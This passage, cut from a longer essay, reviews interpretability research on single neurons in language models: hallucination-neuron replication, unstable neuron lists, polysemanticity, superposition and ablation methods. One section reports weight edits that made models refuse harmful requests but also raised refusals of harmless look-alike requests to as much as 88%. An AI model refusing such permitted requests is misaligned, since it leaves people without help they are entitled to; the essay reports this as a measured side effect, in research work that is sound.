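The test for overlap between datasets assumes that every neuron in the model is equally likely to be selected. This is unrealistic, since a neuron that is almost never active has little chance of being selected on any dataset. If only 1,000 neurons are realistic candidates, the chance that the trivia and NQ-Open lists share at least one is about 4%, compared with the reported 0.01%. The four neurons shared by the trivia and biomedical lists are harder to attribute to chance, since the probability of sharing that many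 would still be only about one in three million.

### Did the retest replicate the original results?

Cavus and colleagues also report that suppressing H-neurons had a significant effect "beyond random same-layer baselines". The accuracies don't establish this:

| Model and dataset | No intervention | H-neurons suppressed | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 |
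| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as suppressing H-neurons, but in the opposite direction. The significance test was McNemar's, which uses the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong, and it compared suppression with no intervention. Showing that H-neurons matter more than random ones would require comparing the effects of suppressing each directly, preferably with many random sets.

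The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because suppressing H-neurons lowered accuracy. We would expect the opposite if these neurons mainly produced false answers. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues included every neuron with a non-zero weight, so some of the suppressed neurons may have been more active during true answers.

The detection results hold up better, but one comparison with the original study is invalid because it mixes two metrics. Cavus and colleagues state that their gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones. Their gap is the AUROC minus 0.5, the value for guessing. The original gap is the accuracy of H-neurons minus the accuracy of random neurons. On TriviaQA, for example, they compare 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 with 76.9% − 62.0% = 14.9 points. They also say that the original gaps come from a different model family, but all three original gaps match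 the results of Gao and colleagues for Gemma 3 4B, the same model that Cavus and colleagues used.

Comparing accuracies is fairer. When Cavus and colleagues trained a classifier on trivia, as in the original study, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on true and false answers) was 71% on TriviaQA, 65% on NQ-Open and 78% on BioASQ, compared with original accuracies of 77%, 71% and 71%. The two studies labeled answers differently, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but detection seems to have replicated at about the original level.

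### Different lists can produce the same refusals

The neurons on an unstable list may or may not affect the model. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested for such effects using several methods of ranking the parts of a network. They ranked the rows of weight matrices and set selected rows to zero. Each row computes one output number. In an MLP, zeroing a row that contains a neuron's $w_{\text{gate}}$ or $w_{\text{in}}$ silences the neuron by making its activation zero. Other rows belong to attention or to the MLP's output.

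In the first test, they zeroed the 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B that each method ranked least important. If the ranking is good, this should do relatively little damage. They also measured how closely the ranking from eight text samples matched the ranking from 128.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after zeroing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda: weight size times typical input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
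| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at identifying which neurons the model could do without. A ranking can be stable because it measures something that hardly depends on the data. For example, sorting neurons by serial number would give the same order every time but wouldn't show which ones the model needs. Stability isn't harmful in itself, though, since the more stable of the last two methods did better.

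Both are attribution methods. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, while layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit for the output back through the network one layer at a time. In the second test, Eswar and colleagues used them to make models refuse harmful requests. They took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and looked for rows that pushed the model toward complying specifically with the harmful ones. They penalized rows that also mattered for ordinary text, then zeroed the top-ranked rows.

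On prompts about hate and crime, the edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B refused 82% to 95% of harmful requests and at most 8% of the matched harmless ones. The unedited model refused 49% of the harmful hate prompts. When Eswar and colleagues instead zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer, the model refused an average of 27% of hate prompts and 26% of crime prompts. When they selected the rows by mean activation, it refused only 12% of hate prompts.

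The two attribution methods chose largely different rows. Across all four models and five categories of harm, the top 1% of rows from each method had a Jaccard similarity of 3% to 6%, which means the two lists shared about 6% to 11% of their rows. Random lists of the same size would have a similarity of about 0.5%. A search can therefore find rows that change the behavior even when other rows can change it too.

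Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many sets of rows can produce it. Alternatively, the two methods may interrupt the same process at different points. In Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients favored early layers and relevance propagation late ones, which would fit this explanation. If each set of rows carried compliance independently, removing one should have left the other working. Removing each set alone and then both together would show how the effects combine and help distinguish these possibilities.

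Someone who only wants to use the edit needs to know whether it works on new prompts and what else it changes. A different list with equally good results wouldn't count against it. These edits had substantial side effects. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and the hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 22 to 34 percentage points. Anyone who claims that particular neurons are the mechanism of refusal must also explain why other lists work.

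### When several explanations pass every test

Lists of neurons can differ because of the data or the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures these two sources of instability separately for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as performing a task. It resamples the data in some experiments and changes the kind of intervention or the search settings in others. A bootstrap reveals only instability due to the data. The comparison between L1 and L2 varies the method.

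Even with unlimited data and a fixed method, several incompatible explanations may meet the chosen standard equally well. The explanation is then non-identifiable. For example, more data can't help determine which of the two identical neurons the L1 probe should select, because their activations never differ.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They counted a circuit as perfect if it still gave every correct answer after they removed the rest of the network.

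They found 85 perfect circuits, then tried to interpret each neuron in them as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fit its activations and the gates before it. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. Because XOR can be computed in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A", interpretations can disagree about the algorithm as well as about what a particular neuron does.

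Causal tests didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues also started with two possible algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger but also do many more things, so it is unclear from these results whether they would have more or fewer interpretations. They are also too large to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues examined only the last few layers of a network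 somewhat larger than the logic-gate ones, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

Some of these circuits may differ only in connections that don't affect the answer, so the counts probably overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations. But preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict or control the network, and they suggest stricter causal criteria for cases where uniqueness is needed.

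*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists underspecification as one of two causes of non-identifiability. In underspecification, which mainly affects probes, many models fit the same observations. An intervention can sometimes help rule some of them out. For example, if two neurons have identical activations but different output vectors, probing can't distinguish them, but silencing each in turn may show that only one affects the answer.

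The other cause is overdetermination, in which several parts of the network are each enough to produce the behavior. This mainly affects interventions. If either of two neurons is enough, silencing one changes nothing, so testing neurons one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Silencing both would reveal their role, but Gemma 3 4B has about 61 billion pairs of MLP neurons, so researchers can't test every pair.

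## Does a neuron have one meaning?

Some neurons appear on more than one list, such as neuron 4146 in layer 16, which was on three of the lists that Cavus and colleagues compiled. To find out what such a neuron does, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, sort the tokens by how strongly they activate the neuron, and read the top ten or twenty passages. If most of the passages are about hospitals, they call it a hospital neuron.

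Reading the passages that activate a neuron most strongly is quick, and these passages often have something striking in common. But they are a tiny part of what the neuron responds to.

### What the top examples leave out

Suppose that 10,000 of a million tokens are about hospitals, which is a base rate of 1%. Precision is the share of the tokens activating the neuron that are about hospitals. Recall is the share of hospital tokens that activate it. Both depend on how strong an activation has to be to count:

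| Activations counted | Tokens | About hospitals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0.2% |
| The 1,000 strongest | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 9% |
| All above zero | 55,500 | 6,000 | 11% | 60% |

The neuron looks like a perfect hospital detector if you read only the 20 tokens that activate it most. Nearly all of the top 1,000 tokens are also about hospitals, but 91% of hospital tokens don't activate the neuron that strongly. Most tokens with a positive activation are unrelated to hospitals.

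Precision also depends on the text. If the neuron is active on a share $r$ of hospital tokens and a share $f$ of all others, and $\pi$ is the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the last row of the table, $r$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 0.05. In a medical corpus where 10% of the tokens are about hospitals, the same neuron's precision would rise from 11% to 57%. The precision of the roughly nine H-neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also depends on the base rate. They classified 70% of trivia answers correctly when about half the answers were false. If only 5% of a model's answers are false, and the H-neurons classify 70% of both true and false answers correctly, only about 11% of the answers they flag will be false.

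Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of data points. Under this definition, naming a unit after a concept means claiming that the set of inputs that activate the unit matches the set of inputs that contain the concept. The top examples are only a small part of the first set, the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.

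### One neuron, three concepts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They summarized each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer outputs at the special token starting the input. They called each number a neuron, although it is a coordinate of the residual stream and not a hidden unit of an MLP.

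In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who saw only one of these sets could have confidently named the neuron after the pattern in it.

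To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences fitting the pattern |
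|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The neurons had readable top examples, but random directions had them just as often. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. That average may come from very few neurons, since the counts for the four corpora add up to only 25 sets, enough to cover at most six neurons in all four.

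Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers a different, narrow part of language. A linear classifier could identify which of the four corpora a sentence came from using BERT's summaries, so the top sentences for any direction come from a different region of the space in each corpus.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they appear at all. One proposed cause is local coherence. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along some direction are often neighbors, and neighbors tend to share a topic. That topic may be unrelated to the direction. The remaining proposed cause is annotator error, which is plausible because both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets.

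Some directions did have a more general meaning. Within each corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for about a quarter of word-neuron pairs. For example, "quick" became steadily rarer in Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 increased. For 5.9% of pairs, the word's frequency changed in the same direction in both the novels and the question-answering passages. We would expect about 3% if the two corpora were unrelated, so some meaning is shared, but most of these trends were specific to one corpus.

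BERT is a small, early model, and there is less reason to expect a coordinate of its residual stream to have a meaning than an MLP neuron, which applies its own nonlinear function. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about neurons in current models. The experiment is still a good reason to test the name given to a neuron on several kinds of text and to check whether random directions would have looked equally meaningful.

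### Testing a written explanation

In 2023, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to automate the naming of neurons. For each of about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 generated a short explanation, such as "days of the week", from examples of the neuron's activations. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

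Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron is active on all texts that match the explanation and on no others. They had GPT-3.5 write matching texts and searched a large corpus for texts that activated the neuron.

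On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the texts that matched their explanations, and only 50% of the texts that activated them matched those explanations. (Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, the reverse of the usage above, because they treat the explanation as the detector and the neuron as its target.) The "days of the week" neuron was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

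The score missed such errors because it used only five top-activating texts and five random texts per neuron. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to "2000". The mistake can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 1 text in 10,000 does, the chance is about 0.05%. Across the 300 explanations, the score correlated slightly negatively (−0.1) with how well the explanation did in the audit.

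Huang and colleagues also trained probes on groups of neurons to predict whether a text matched an explanation. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions. A probe on the explained neuron alone scored 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron. A probe on the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to the one being tested scored 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. The explanations helped in choosing a single neuron but made little difference in choosing a group of 16.

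Huang and colleagues also tested neurons by intervention. For a neuron said to represent years, they ran the model on a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. The test is demanding, since other neurons may carry the same information, but a neuron claimed to represent the year should pass it.

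These results concern an old model and the first large attempt at automatic explanations, so they aren't a fair measure of what is possible now. The audit also counted every activation above zero, however weak. One of the main disagreements in the recent debate is whether weak activations should count.

### Superposition, the standard explanation

Researchers have usually attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which many concepts share the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. For example, "dog" is an activation of 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, while "apple" is 1 and 0.5. Concepts represented this way can interfere with each other. If "dog" and "heart" occur together, the sum of their activations may look like "apple".

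Interference matters less in a large network. The cosine similarity between two random directions among $d$ neurons (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.18 for 30 neurons and 0.008 for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If $k$ other concepts are active at equal strength, their combined interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.04 for 20 concepts in that layer. The network can therefore store far more than 14,336 concepts there, as long as few of them are active at once.

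A network can have polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, without representing more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose one concept raises two neurons by 1 each, and another raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both neurons respond to both concepts because neither concept's direction lines up with a single neuron. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere.

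In either case, single neurons would be the wrong thing to study, which is why many researchers turned to features from sparse autoencoders. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports similar evidence from AlexNet, an early image classifier, where explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on the principal components of the activations.

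### The case for neurons in 2026

In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders. The dispute intensified in October, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence and OpenAI's 2023 explanations.

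Much of the early evidence that one neuron can have several meanings came from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, these changes shouldn't have helped. Another famous example was a car detector that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover the car from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

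The essay estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can have a positive job and a negative one. According to the essay, a neuron that seems to have several meanings often has one meaning that has broadened. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

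Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the 90% a rough number that depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a "Titanic" neuron's strong activations are about the ship, while its weak ones include other voyages and steam engines. Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may differ.

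Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees in part, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons add their outputs to its 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Splitting a model's weights into components also yielded fewer active MLP components than neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

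There is good reason to leave the weak activations out of a neuron's description if they hardly affect the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations for each token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

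This is good evidence that strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the loss. But different neurons are kept for each token, so it doesn't mean that the model could run on the same 7.8% of its neurons throughout. The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so a rare behavior could change a lot without changing the loss much.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" by what caused them and how later neurons used them. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The study also includes random-direction baselines. These matter a lot after the BERT experiment, because readable modes are a reason to prefer neurons only if random directions don't have equally readable ones.

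They also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

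This is a big improvement on the explanations from 2023, and the repair test goes well beyond reading top examples. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about Colorado. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The base rate also matters. If a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out will strongly activate the neuron.

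### Looking at what a neuron adds

So far, we have described neurons by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, so its contribution may be simpler than the list of things that activate it.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs could easily call the neuron polysemantic, even though it contributes the same word in both cases. An existing automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

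Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributed one concept in one passage and a different one in the next would not count toward that figure. The result is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which measures something else.

The answer also depends on the tool used to interpret the output vectors. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates a vector from the middle of a model into words, using gradients averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average, and they propose an improved version. A bad translation could hide a second concept or suggest one that isn't there.

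### How many neurons, and on which text?

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, one reply to Goodfire, the group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether Goodfire's result would hold in other models. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold.

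| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched its shared expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

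Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. In two other such models, expert neurons were unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

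This shows that a complete explanation of even one prediction may be very long. It doesn't show that neurons are hard to interpret, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have one clear job. Gemma-3-27B has about 240 H-neurons, less than a thousandth of the number it uses for a single token. A list that short might include neurons that affect hallucination, but it can't cover everything the model does to produce a false answer.

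Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend on which prompts and documents it tested. The post says this matters because interpretability is meant to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. The H-neurons in Llama-3.1-8B show why unfamiliar text matters, since they failed only on the questions about invented things.

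### A readable neuron may not explain the behavior

Even if Cammarata is right about 90% of poles, a neuron with one clear meaning may have little to do with the behavior a researcher wants to explain. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. Each of these neurons can have a clear meaning and still have almost no effect on the model's answer by itself.

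Readable neurons can be useful without explaining a behavior. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their top examples, descriptions and output vectors, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labeled examples.

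A good description of an H-neuron could also show that its label is wrong. If the neuron turned out to respond to rare names, it would have a single clear meaning other than hallucination. It might still help cause false answers, for instance by making the model guess when a name is unfamiliar. Testing this requires changing the neuron's activation and counting the false answers.

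## What does switching a neuron off or up show?

Different ways of changing a neuron's activation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron. Even switching a neuron off can be done in several ways, because the rest of the model always receives some number from it. The researcher has to choose a replacement value, and the result depends on that choice.

### Four ways to switch a neuron off

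Let $a(x)$ be the neuron's activation on input $x$, and let $f(x, v)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the researcher sets that activation to $v$. The four common methods differ only in $v$:

| Ablation | Replacement value $v$ | Chance of the right answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $a(x)$ | 88% |
| Zero | $0$ | 5% |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[a(x')]$, the average over many inputs | 88% |
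| Resampling | $a(x')$ for a randomly chosen input $x'$ | 88% |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}(f(x,v),\, f(x,a(x)))$ | 88% |

In the last row, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered output is from the normal one. Li and Janson (2024) proposed this version in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It uses the constant that changes the output least on average.

The right-hand column describes an invented neuron whose activation $a$ is always between 9.9 and 10.1. The model answers correctly with probability $\sigma(0.5a - 3)$, which is about 88% when $a$ is 10 and 5% when $a$ is 0. Zero ablation therefore makes the neuron look vital, while mean ablation makes it look irrelevant. Both results are correct. The model needs a value near 10 there because its other weights were trained with that value present, but the neuron varies too little to separate true answers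 from false ones.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean isn't always safe either. If a neuron is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, a value it never takes. Resampling, which uses the neuron's value from another input, gives a realistic 0 or 10, but half the time it is the wrong value for the current input. Li and Janson call this spoofing because the replacement inserts false information. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the neuron carried.

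Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that to spoofing. They compared ablation methods on GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. They ablated attention heads and whole MLPs, so the shares could be quite different for single neurons.

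Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. Researchers have to fit the constant to data. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 training steps. The constant can also hide a neuron's role if the prompts are too uniform. For example, if every prompt has the same answer, a constant that always pushes toward that answer will make the neuron look unimportant.

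Zero ablation can even strengthen the signal it is supposed to remove. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, with a midpoint $m$ of 4. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe any replacement value by its dose, which one can write as

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a(x) - m}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal of the opposite statement. Setting this neuron to zero on the false statement gives a dose of 2, or twice the normal "false" signal. On the true statement it gives −2, which is a stronger "false" signal than a real false statement produces.

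### Damage from unusual values

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the effect of ablation depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when they used each neuron's most common value, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. It fell to between 18% and 27% when they used activations from random or machine-generated text.

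Later layers were trained on the combinations of activations that real text produces, but an intervention can create combinations that no text would produce. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda warn that models may then behave erratically, in ways that have little to do with the component's normal function.

Scaling a neuron up raises the same problem. Multiplying its activation by $\alpha$ changes the residual stream by

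$$(\alpha - 1)\, a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

Doubling therefore moves the stream as far as silencing does, but in the opposite direction, and tripling moves it twice as far. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{Swish}(0.5a - 8)$ and $a$ never exceeds 10 in ordinary text, so the later neuron's output stays close to zero. If $a$ is 10, doubling it raises that output to 1.8, and tripling it raises the output to 7. The experiment would show a large effect through a connection that the model never uses in ordinary text.

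The effect of doubling may not predict the effect of tripling either. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they amplified a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, but this correction began to weaken beyond a factor of two. However, they scaled whole layers, and the H-neurons are a tiny share of each layer, so tripling them probably disturbs the residual stream much less.

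One useful control is a change of the same size with unrelated content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of an image model with making random changes of equal length at the same positions. If both do the same damage, that damage is weak evidence of what the block computes.

### When removing a neuron changes nothing

An ablation can also miss a neuron that matters. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a behavior, silencing one changes nothing, and only silencing both reveals their role. Real groups of neurons can be partly redundant in this way. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons, two of which could largely restore the behavior without the strongest one.

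The rest of the network may also offset the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then compared two numbers:

- The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, the score from which the model computes that answer's probability.
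- The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer and let all later layers respond.

Without compensation, the two would be about equal in size. When McGrath and colleagues replaced attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less.

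Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect when removing single attention heads on ordinary training text. They found it in several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token, though it sometimes more than made up for the removed head. Part of this compensation was a side effect of normalization. Before computing probabilities, a model divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. They roughly estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

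Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation isn't a reaction to damage. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the first one adds. Removing the first neuron then lowers the logit by 0.3 instead of 1. The later neuron is following the same rule as before, even though the network seems to have repaired 70% of the damage.

To test this idea, they varied the activations of one or two important neurons in each of four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights like the later neuron in the example, and 16 reinforced the signal. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, which is consistent with the earlier 30% because that figure concerned attention heads. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation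 goes further than the evidence, which comes from one true-or-false task and a small circuit in GPT-2. They also selected units whose output vectors involved words for truth or falsity.

A small ablation effect is a fair measure of a neuron's net contribution if a counterweight caused it, but if a backup caused it, the neuron would matter a great deal once the backup was gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing a first set of components, measuring all the others again, and ranking them by how much their effects have grown. This requires one more round of tests instead of a test of every pair. The paper also proves that measuring components one by one in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

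### When three neurons break everything

A very large effect can mislead as much as no effect. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked its units by how much their activations changed. They then silenced the top units one by one until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Silencing three units was enough in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.2 to about 22,400, and it answered simple questions with garbled characters.

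(The abstract gives an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure belongs to the much smaller Gemma-7B. Most of the critical units also lie in the matrix that produces the MLP's output, so they are probably coordinates of that output and not neurons in the usual sense.)

The model can't produce coherent text when these three units are silenced, so they are as necessary for refusing harmful requests, writing code and answering in French as they are for hallucination. Its scores fell to zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried. The factual score fell from 24% to zero and a mathematical reasoning score fell from 91% to zero, so the result for factual questions by Quirke's measure of specificity is 24 − 91 = −67 points.

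Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical units by other factors. The table shows the resulting perplexity of two models on Wikipedia text.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B (7 units) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 26 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

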